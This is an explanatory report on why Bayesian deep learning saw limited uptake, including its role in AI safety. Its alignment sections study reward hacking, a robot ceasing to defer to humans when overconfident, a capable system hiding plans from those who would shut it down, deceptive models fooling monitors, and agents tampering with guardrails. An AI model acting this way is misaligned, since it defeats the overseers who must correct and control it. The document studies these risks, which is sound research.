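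Transport for London licensed some of Wayve's vehicles in 2026 for rides through Uber, with a trained driver on board throughout as the safeguard, according to the University of Warwick. Because the driver watches the road the whole time, the car does not need to detect when it needs help. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes another approach, which the university developed with Wayve and presented to a United Nations body. It involves testing the datasets behind a self-driving system against the conditions in which the system is supposed to operate. This is closer to what American crash investigators recommended after the 2016 Tesla crash than to Kendall and Gal's work.

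A regulator would have trouble writing a rule that required good uncertainty estimates. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the body that advises the US government on science, lists two relevant research gaps: there is no general way to represent uncertainty about complex predictions, such as the outline of a tumour or the paths of all the vehicles near a car, or to calibrate it. Engineers often use a bell curve in many dimensions, which can fit badly. If an oncoming car will either turn left or go straight on, a single bell curve peaks between the two paths, where the car is unlikely to be.

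Uncertainty estimates should be easier to calibrate for a self-driving car's predictions than for predictions about tumours. The National Academies point out that a few seconds after the car predicts where other vehicles will go, it can detect where they went, so engineers could correct a simple measure of its confidence while it drives.

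## Did AI alignment researchers think the programme addressed their problem?

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Alignment researchers took an early interest in uncertainty, especially about what people want, but few saw Bayesian neural networks as a solution to the failures that worried them most.

### Mistakes and wrong goals

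Langosco and colleagues gave a small example of such a failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on a video game, CoinRun, in which the reward was a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. The agents had kept their skills in the new levels but had learned the wrong goal.

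Bayesian deep learning is meant to catch mistakes such as an agent falling into a pit because the new level looks strange. Low confidence of clearing the pit could make the agent stop. But an agent that runs past the coin need not be uncertain about anything. It may predict with 99% confidence that it will reach the end of the level, and be right 99% of the time. Calibration measures how well predictions match outcomes, regardless of whether anyone wanted those outcomes. Accurate predictions could even do harm in a more capable system. If the system correctly predicts that people would switch it off if they understood its plan, accurate predictions help it hide the plan.

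Uncertainty might still help if the system were uncertain about the goal itself. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" explain the training rewards equally well. A system that gave weight to both would find that they conflict once the coin moves, and could ask which one people meant.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted something like this programme. Its 2016 agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, lists eight research topics, starting with "inductive ambiguity identification". This means detecting cases where the training data leave the right answer open, so that a person can decide. A good posterior would do this in principle, because the plausible weight settings would give different answers in exactly those cases.

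In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley applied the idea to goals. A designer writes a reward function for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. She doesn't think about lava, because there is none on the training maps. A robot that took her reward function literally might later walk straight through some. The paper's robot treats the written reward, w̃, only as evidence about the true one, w:

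P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(w)

M is the environment the designer had in mind. The first term on the right is high if a robot following w̃ in M would score well under w. M contains no lava, so w̃ gives no information about how bad lava is. The posterior therefore stays wide on how bad lava is, and a cautious planner goes around it.

### The off-switch game

The same Berkeley group used uncertainty about goals to explain why a robot might let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. If u is the action's value to the human, acting has an expected value of E[u] and switching off has a value of 0. A human who knows u will allow the action only if u is positive, so proposing it has an expected value of E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than E[u] or 0.

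Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −20. The table shows the average value of acting and of asking a human, first if the human always decides correctly and then if they decide wrongly 5% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act | Ask, perfect human | Ask, human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.35 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.40 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.50 |

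A robot that is 70% sure of what the human wants has a strong reason to ask, but at 99% it has almost none, and if the human sometimes errs, it does better by its own estimate to go ahead. This is a problem if the 99% is inaccurate. Ryan Carey pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the incentive to defer can vanish when the designers have made a mistake in the robot's model or prior. If the prior gives the true reward function a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. The robot may then become confident in a wrong reward function and stop asking when the human most needs to stop it.

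So the argument works only if the robot is uncertain where it should be, and the experiments with dead pixels showed that Bayesian neural networks had trouble with this.

### Uncertain reward models

The reward functions in these papers were simple, whereas a chatbot's has to cover almost anything people might ask. Developers therefore train a network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer:

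P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r is the score the reward model gives each answer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. An ordinary reward model is a point estimate, and the training pushes the chatbot towards any answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers usually counter it by penalising the chatbot for drifting too far from its original version, but the penalty can also hold back real improvements.

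Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles of reward models that judge summaries. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, and was trained on a random half of the data. They first used the ensemble to choose which pairs of summaries people should compare, because at five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years. From 16 random pairs, they used the ensemble to pick the one that looked most informative, and repeated this until they had 4,096 pairs. The resulting reward models were no better than those trained on pairs chosen at random.

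To find out why, they replaced the human choices with those of a network trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the correct probability for every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, and the latter explains about 13% of the variance. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so a calibration test alone would not have revealed the problem. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. If so, pretraining, which makes reward models easier to train, also makes their uncertainty estimates worse.

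Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got better results by lowering the reward when reward models disagreed. Suppose five reward models all give a sensible answer 3 points, and give an off-topic answer 12, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The off-topic answer has the higher mean, 4 against 3. It scores lower, 2 against 3, if the ensemble uses its lowest member's score. It also scores lower if the ensemble subtracts half the variance from the mean. The off-topic answer's variance is 16, so its score falls to −4, while the sensible answer stays at 3.

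Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judgement and made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. The ensemble then chose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Averaging the ensemble's scores eventually led to worse choices as the number of candidates grew, but the two cautious rules did not. When the researchers trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drift. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

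Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. At Google, they tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion on human preference data by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Reward models built on them had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, but when two with different pretraining were used to pick the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Ensembles benefited from this diversity. On one summarising task, answers chosen by an ensemble with separate pretraining beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

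The ensembles still did not stop reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues trained chatbots to score well on them and found five hacks that every member rewarded. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in one set of human preference data, but about half of the chatbot's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

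If all five reward models in the earlier example had given the off-topic answer 12 points, its lowest score would have been 12 and its variance 0, so no cautious rule could have rejected it. Ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, and reinforcement learning moves the chatbot's answers away from that data. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that Monte Carlo dropout may have the same problem.

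Work on the subject has continued. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers the main rules for combining scores:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r / β)]

As β grows, the result approaches the mean, and as β shrinks it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the off-topic answer, the formula with β = 1 gives 2.2, while the bell-curve version gives −4, which is lower than the scores from all five reward models. Hahami and colleagues stress that the correction is useful only if the variance tracks how wrong the reward model is.

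Nobody has settled which method best estimates a reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation on the last layer, and found that none was consistently better. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The study did not test whether better estimates reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports that they do, using conformal prediction on three sets of preference data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in grid worlds, which are tiny simulated environments very different from the settings where chatbots are used.

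Even a perfect reward model would not solve the coin problem, because the CoinRun agents got the correct reward throughout training and still learned to head for the end of the level rather than for the coin.

### Fewer than one in a hundred

Marius Hobbhahn started a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning because he thought it was relevant to AI safety. He changed his mind after about a year, and in January 2022 he asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?* He collected their answers and his own views in *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety* (2023), which advised that probably less than 1% of alignment researchers should work on the subject.

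One of his reasons was that Bayesian versions of new networks usually lagged years behind the originals and needed far more computation. He also expected advanced AI to be a messy patchwork of deep learning modules, so making every module Bayesian would guarantee nothing about the whole system. McAllister and colleagues had argued almost the opposite for self-driving cars, but their car had three components with clearly defined jobs.

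Hobbhahn's most relevant objection was that other research, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network), was better suited to the biggest long-run risks. He expected these to come from deception and from failures of inner alignment, in which a system learns a goal other than the one its training rewarded, as in CoinRun. He later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

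In his 2022 post he had argued that even if someone could quantify how unaligned an AI system was, the system would still be unaligned. But the measurement would still be useful, since a developer who had it could decide not to release the system. A better version of his objection is that Bayesian neural networks might not provide such a measurement at all, because they estimate uncertainty about predictions, and a deceptive system may predict very well.

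Sebastian Farquhar, who later led the work on semantic entropy in *Nature*, replied that he had started his own doctorate for the same reason and shared the doubts. He still saw value in the field because many possible failures of advanced AI involve dangerous mistakes in generalisation, and because researchers should not assume that the latest trend will last. Another commenter, called Vanessa, pointed out that some approaches to alignment rely on confidence thresholds to avoid catastrophic errors. Hobbhahn still saw Bayesian work as a hedge in case larger networks did not generalise well enough.

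By 2026, Bayesian deep learning was almost absent from the AI safety literature. There is a good case for giving it more attention in the tools that judge other models. Developers use tests and automated monitors to decide whether a model is deceptive or dangerous, and these monitors are often neural networks too. A monitor trained on known kinds of deception may give a confident verdict on a kind that was absent from its training data. Hobbhahn's objection has less force here, because this is an ordinary mistake on an unfamiliar input. Detecting such inputs is still hard, however, because a deceptive model might produce outputs that look entirely familiar.

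### Bengio's predictor

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks Bayesian reasoning can address alignment directly. He would put the uncertainty in a system that is separate from the agent and has no goals of its own. This system estimates how likely each of the agent's proposed actions is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. The block works whether the agent is confused or skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, provided the system can foresee the harm.

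Bengio described the approach in a 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, then worked out some of the mathematics. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, all compatible with the evidence. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the member who is right about a danger, whereas the most pessimistic member's estimate is always at least as high as the true risk. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the method chooses the theory τ that maximises

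P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

where D is the data and x is the proposed action in its context. The probability of harm under the chosen theory becomes the cautious estimate.

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the probability of harm under them is 0.1%, 40% and 90% respectively. A point estimate that kept only the most probable theory would give a risk of 0.1%, while the Bayesian average is about 15%. The cautious estimate comes from the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. The products are 0.0007, 0.1 and 0.045, so the cautious estimate is the second theory's 40%.

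That is still too low if the third theory is true. But Bengio and colleagues prove that, given enough independent observations, the true theory will have the highest posterior probability. Another theory can then have a larger product than the true one only if it predicts more harm, so the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk. They have a separate result for observations that depend on each other, as an agent's usually do.

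The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior probability above zero. Carey's objection to the off-switch game applies here too. If every candidate theory omits a danger, choosing a pessimistic one does not help, just as taking the lowest score did not help when all the reward models gave lists high scores. The theorem also doesn't establish how many observations are enough, although further assumptions can give a rate. Applying it also requires computing the posterior, which is very hard even for a small image classifier. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that estimating these probabilities and defining harm are open problems. They also consider an agent that tampers with the guardrail so that it records no harm when harm has occurred.

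A guardrail can also be too cautious. Among thousands of plausible theories, a few will predict harm from almost any action, so a guardrail that blocked an action whenever any theory predicted harm would block nearly everything. Weighting the theories by plausibility reduces this problem but gives less protection against a danger that only an improbable theory predicts.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) developed the proposal into "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and answer questions about it without acting in it. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. He told 80,000 Hours that developers would need to change only the training objective and how they process the data, and that the predictor is not trained by reinforcement learning. Avoiding reinforcement learning would remove one source of wrong goals, since the CoinRun agents learned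 theirs that way.

In July 2026 LawZero announced a formal safety case for the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio and 15 co-authors, argues that the constraints that make the predictor accurate also penalise coordinated deception. In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. But training searches for good predictors rather than drawing them at random, so his argument is reassuring only if training does not favour predictors with goals. He also said that the predictor might withhold knowledge but would not lie. An operator could allow for withheld knowledge by blocking any action that the predictor does not confidently rate as safe, though this would cause more false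 alarms.

The 2026 paper's guarantees cover goals that arise within the predictor, but the paper notes that someone could still use the predictor as part of an agent. A user could ask which plan is most likely to achieve some aim and have a program carry out the answer. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that the proposal would face the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI, and expresses doubt that the method would produce the intended system. The safety case is a mathematical argument, and a working guardrail would also need a predictor that can analyse a capable agent's plans well enough to identify the harm in them.

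## Why did Bayesian deep learning remain a minority approach?

In a 2024 position paper, *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, Papamarkou and 24 other researchers in the field called mainstream adoption of their methods "sluggish" in both research and applications, and named computing cost as the main obstacle. They also conceded that if estimating uncertainty costs more than training a point estimate, it may be wiser to spend the money on better predictions.

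Some of the position paper's 25 authors have since become more pessimistic. In a July 2024 interview, Helmholtz Munich's *Building Reliable AI*, Vincent Fortuin predicted that Bayesian principles would become a "key differentiator" in AI over the next decade. A year later, in a commentary on the position paper (Neptune's *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (2025)), he acknowledged that the methods had not worked in practice until very recently. In May 2026 he, Papamarkou, Andrew Gordon Wilson and five more of the original group wrote *Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent* (2026) with 22 others. They consider a full posterior over a language model's weights out of reach in realistic systems.

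They now want to put the Bayesian reasoning in the software that decides which models and tools an agent should use. In one of their examples, this controller tracks the probability that a program will pass its tests. Suppose the probability starts at 60%, and a reviewing model approves 90% of working programs and 30% of broken ones. After an approval, Bayes' rule gives 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or 82%, and the controller can use this to decide whether another check is worthwhile given the risk of delivering broken code. This takes one line of arithmetic about one yes-or-no question, rather than a distribution over billions of weights. The researchers present their examples as starting points and concede that there is little evidence so far that ordinary prompting needs this kind of help.

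### How low was the uptake?

Most of the evidence for limited uptake is testimony. Fortuin says the 2024 paper came about because the field's annual symposium on approximate Bayesian inference was attracting fewer junior researchers, but he gives no attendance figures. The description of adoption as "sluggish" also comes from people who wanted more of it. In early 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no publicised industrial deployments, but they had missed Uber's.

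The claim that Bayesian methods stayed marginal is fairly safe for the largest models, because the field's leaders make it themselves. It is much less certain for small networks inside companies, which have no reason to announce what they use. Publication counts would be hard to interpret, because papers about Bayesian neural networks could multiply while nobody used the networks, and it is unclear whether papers about deep ensembles should count. Asking engineers which uncertainty estimates their systems rely on would be more informative.

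### Computing cost

The strongest evidence that heavy computation limited uptake comes from David Rügamer, another of the 25, and Emanuel Sommer, who think the problem is nearly solved. Their paper *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026) argues that outdated beliefs about sampling hold back its adoption. Sampling from the posterior used to take 10 or 100 times as long as ordinary training, but they say it now takes about as long as the ordinary training run that finds a good starting point. However, each prediction requires a separate pass for every stored sample, which they estimate can make prediction up to 1,000 times as computationally demanding, even with the work spread over several processors.

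For a popular product, prediction costs matter more than training costs. Suppose a company spends $1 million on training a model and $2 million a year on running it. Doubling the training cost adds $1 million once, whereas using ten passes per prediction instead of one adds $18 million every year. Even the leading companies were short of processors for training a single large model, so Papamarkou and colleagues don't accept the argument, sometimes made by defenders of ensembles, that the passes can run in parallel.

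Heavy computation can't be the whole explanation, though, because some of the methods don't need it. The Laplace approximation and SWAG add little computation to training, and Papamarkou and colleagues cite Bayesian networks that need only a quarter as many parameters as ordinary ones. Uber's dropout estimates took under ten milliseconds. If computation had been the only obstacle, these less demanding methods should have become routine for small networks.

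The methods that need less compute may also capture less of the uncertainty. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that the more training the members of an ensemble share, the less they disagree. This limits ensembles of low-rank adapters, which share all their pretraining, and methods such as SWAG that stay close to one trained network. The paper also describes an error that no posterior over one architecture can reveal. If no model of a given size can learn some rule, every plausible setting of its weights gets the rule wrong in a similar way, so the predictions agree and appear confident.

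### What else the same money buys

Suppose a developer has five times the computation needed to train a language model with a billion weights. She can train five copies from different random starting weights and average their predictions, or train one model with five billion weights on the same text.

Part of a language model's loss is irreducible, because nobody can fully predict the next word. The rest shrinks as the model grows. In one family of models trained on a text collection called Dolma, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−0.246), where N is the number of weights. Multiplying the number of weights by five therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 5^(−0.246) = 0.67, a reduction of about a third. Across all the public families they fitted, the reduction would be between 26% and 40%.

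An ensemble removes only the part of the loss that comes from disagreement among its members, so here disagreement would have to make up a third of the reducible loss for the ensemble to match a single larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report that, with the total number of weights and the amount of data fixed, ensembles become competitive with one larger model at larger scales. This happens because disagreement shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.152) for this family, more slowly than the reducible loss. If disagreement made up 20% of the reducible loss in a small model, it would make up about 31% in a model 100 times as large.

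When a developer has run out of text, combining several models can lower loss more than training one larger model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, reused many times. By their fitted curve, a model with 300 million weights has a loss of 3.60, one with 1.5 billion would have 3.46, and no single model of any size would get below 3.43. Three of the 300-million-weight models combined beat that limit, and five would reach about 3.39 if the gains follow the pattern they found.

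Whether a larger model is the better choice depends on which is scarcer, text or computation. While text was plentiful, a larger model was probably better, at least at smaller scales, which fits Papamarkou and colleagues' concession. That may change, because the computation spent on pretraining is growing fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows only 3%, according to estimates cited by Kim and colleagues.

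Developers might adopt ensembles without using their uncertainty estimates. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-weight model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A developer would naturally deploy the single model because it needs only one pass per prediction, but this would lose the disagreement between ensemble members. According to Abe and colleagues, that disagreement added little warning anyway, but a developer who wanted it would have to run all eight models.

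Bayesian methods also had to beat ensembles, and Papamarkou and colleagues left it open whether any computationally practical method could. Sommer and Rügamer think sampling now does. Their best case is a regression task with a tiny network, where an ensemble needed 35 members to match one sampling run. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 11 million weights, sampling reached 91% accuracy and a log-likelihood of −0.26, compared with 90% and −0.30 for the ensemble. Those are real gains, but too small to give an engineer with a working ensemble much reason to switch.

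Sommer and Rügamer's most interesting result for safety came from Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, of which they sampled 218 million. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose from 0.80 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.95, but the model's loss on English text worsened from 4.20 to 4.40. Someone choosing a model by loss alone would reject the Bayesian version, even though its better detection might justify the higher loss in a warning system.

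### What researchers get credit for

The way researchers judge each other's work probably encouraged the second choice. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and recorded what each one presented as a merit. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Performance consistently meant average correctness across individual predictions, all weighted equally. Under that measure, a method gets no extra credit for flagging its dangerous mistakes.

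Fortuin illustrates the problem with two programs that predict travel times to work. The program with the lower average squared error sends a commuter through the city, and he arrives two minutes late. The other would have sent him along the highway and got him there on time. The example shows that the more accurate program can lead to a worse decision, but not that anyone needs Bayesian methods. The program that led to the better decision had no uncertainty estimate either, and its errors just happened to fall on the slower routes.

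Birhane and colleagues' figures are good evidence of what authors boast about, but weaker evidence of why a particular method failed to spread. Their sample ends before large language models became dominant. It also includes a Bayesian paper that succeeded by the field's usual standards, which they quote as reporting the efficient training of Bayesian models on more than 100 million Netflix film ratings. Companies also do not have to please conference reviewers, so an uncertainty estimate that reliably saved money would have been worth using even if it did not lead to a publication.

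Bayesian researchers also had trouble saying what should replace accuracy. Papamarkou and colleagues admit that their field has not agreed on metrics, datasets or benchmarks, which they attribute to the difficulty of defining its goals. They recommend tests in which a system makes a series of decisions, such as choosing experiments. An outsider comparing methods in 2019 would have found that ordinary networks usually won on image benchmarks, so advocates of Bayesian networks first had to persuade people that other measures mattered.

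### Software and timing

Fortuin thinks Bayesian deep learning is still too hard to use. An ordinary network takes a few lines of code, but for a Bayesian one an engineer has to choose a prior and an inference algorithm, then find an implementation that works with the network's normalisation layers and weight precision. Sommer and Rügamer add that the faster samplers are very sensitive to their settings, that there is little published guidance on choosing those settings, and that there are no good tools yet for storing and serving thousands of posterior samples.

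Monte Carlo dropout fits well with the view that poor software limited uptake, because it needed almost no new code and spread fastest. But Daxberger and colleagues released a package in 2021 that automates the Laplace approximation, Papamarkou and colleagues list several other libraries, and the methods still did not become mainstream. Training a large language model is also extremely difficult, and companies built the software for it because they wanted the result. I think poor software was more a consequence of weak demand than a cause of it, though it must have put off some researchers.

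Delays also limited uptake. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, but Antorán Cabiscol finished his thesis on Bayesian inference for it in 2024, by which time the field's attention had moved to language models. He had to resolve several conflicts between the Laplace approximation and ordinary practice, including early stopping and normalisation layers. He calls rebuilding deep learning around Bayesian inference "a lost cause" and prefers to add uncertainty to networks that others have already trained. The delay mainly affects methods that depend on a network's internal details. Ensembles and temperature scaling work on a new architecture as soon as it appears, and Kuhn and colleagues published semantic entropy within months of ChatGPT's release.

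### Who would act on the estimate?

An uncertainty estimate is worth computing only if it can change a decision. Tesla's 2016 braking system had no policy for objects it could not identify, so a better estimate would not have changed its behavior. Uber and Meta already had to decide when to sound an alarm or which video to show, and they used Bayesian estimates to make those decisions. This pattern fits the history better than computational demands alone, because it explains why methods that needed little extra compute caught on in a few places and were ignored in most others.

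Doctors routinely refer difficult patients to specialists, so medicine already has people who could act on a model's uncertainty warning. Yet most research on referral by uncertainty still uses stored data. Evidently, having someone to receive the warning is not enough. The uncertainty estimate must also be good enough to trust, and the tests on intensive-care patients suggest that it often was not.

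Papamarkou and colleagues come close to this explanation when they ask which uses of language models would benefit from Bayesian tools and call for more convincing applications. Sommer and Rügamer, who partly answer that question, think the benefit is clearest when a language model is used to classify, such as sorting patients by urgency, and still unclear when it generates open-ended text.

These causes reinforced one another, so their effects are hard to separate. The small advantage over simpler methods probably mattered most. Companies spend heavily on computing for larger models because the improvement is obvious, and they would probably have paid for better software and extra passes too if Bayesian networks had prevented expensive mistakes. The cold posterior results made that benefit harder to believe in, since Bayesian networks using the standard posterior often predicted worse than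 ordinary networks.

### Rejected or absorbed?

Some Bayesian researchers could reply that their ideas were widely adopted under other names. Dropout, deep ensembles and the usual way of tuning chatbots on human feedback all have Bayesian interpretations.

The interpretation of chatbot tuning is the least obvious. Developers often train a model to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the tuned model's distribution over answers x, π₀ is the pretrained model's distribution, r is the reward, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from π₀. Korbak and colleagues showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that this is a form of variational inference. Define a target distribution

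π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r(x) and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, so the best model is π\*. π\* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

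Suppose the pretrained model gives a blunt answer 80% of the time and a polite one 20% of the time, and the blunt answer has a reward of 0 and the polite one a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the polite answer's weight grows by a factor of e², or 7.4, and its probability rises to 65%. With β = 5, its probability rises only to 23%.

The mathematics is correct, but this posterior is a distribution over answers, and the tuned model still has a single set of weights. The "likelihood" also measures what people reward, which need not be evidence of what is true. If raters preferred a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know", the same calculation would raise the falsehood from 20% to 65%. Direct preference optimisation has the same target, π\*, and it left Mistral-7B badly miscalibrated. A procedure can therefore be Bayesian in this sense and still damage calibration, the property that the safety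 argument was about.

The interpretation also did not change practice much. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often achieves little more than stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance.

Most engineers still switch dropout off when the network makes predictions, which discards the uncertainty estimate that dropout can provide. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods, but researchers now routinely list them as approximations to the posterior. *BLIPs* (2025), a paper on the forces between atoms, describes them this way, though Sommer and Rügamer accept that description only in special cases.

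Papamarkou and colleagues treat being Bayesian as a matter of degree. That is reasonable for comparing approximations, but it makes it too easy to claim that mainstream deep learning has absorbed Bayesian methods. An ordinary network trained with weight decay sits at a peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior, so by a loose enough standard nearly all deep learning was Bayesian from the start, even though such training does not tell users when to distrust the network.

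Prior-data fitted networks meet a stricter test, since people would not have built them without Bayesian reasoning. Engineers draw a huge number of artificial datasets from a prior and train one network to predict the missing labels in each. Given a new dataset, the network estimates the Bayesian average prediction directly, without computing a posterior over its weights. According to *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025), the best-known example, TabPFN, made better predictions in five seconds than any rival did after four hours of tuning. Those results are for tables of up to 10,000 examples, where data are scarce enough for a good prior to help.

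## How did other safety work win adoption?

Researchers also gave safety reasons for training models on human feedback, defending networks against deliberate attacks and testing models for dangerous capabilities. Training on human feedback became a standard step in building chatbots. Researchers published thousands of papers on defences against attack, but few companies used these defences. Testing for dangerous capabilities spread quickly among the leading developers, with governments pushing for it.

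### Training on human feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) began with the safety problem that designers often cannot specify exactly what they want, which leaves room for reward hacking. It cited a paper by Amodei and colleagues on this risk, and Dario Amodei was an author of both papers.

In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices and supplies the reward for training. Scoring all of the system's behaviour by hand would take hundreds or thousands of hours, but this method needed feedback on less than 1% of it. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task come to 35 to 58 minutes. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned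 to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function.

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method included an uncertainty estimate. They trained several reward predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it worsened performance on some tasks.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned with the approach. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred the tuned one 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks that required answering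 only from a supplied text, the tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The two main tuning runs for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. But tuning made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an alignment tax and warn that developers might not adopt a technique with a high one. They removed most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the tuning.

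A Bayesian neural network needs extra passes for every answer, which adds computation. InstructGPT's training method could reduce computation, because it let a company get answers that people liked better from a model 135 times smaller. OpenAI's customers were already using early versions when the paper came out, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year. Other developers followed, some with simpler methods such as DPO. The commercial benefit is enough to explain this adoption without outside pressure.

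It is less clear how much safety spread with the method. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. It also sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to hedge partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

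### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker usually looks for the altered image x′ that solves

maximise loss(f(x′), y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here f is the network and ε limits the change. A common limit is 8/255, so each colour value changes by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. The argument for this work was that nobody should rely on a network in a car or a malware filter if an attacker can choose its output. Safety researchers add that reward hacking exploits a network's weaknesses much as an attacker would.

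The literature on adversarial examples is large. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, kept a list of papers on the subject that had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

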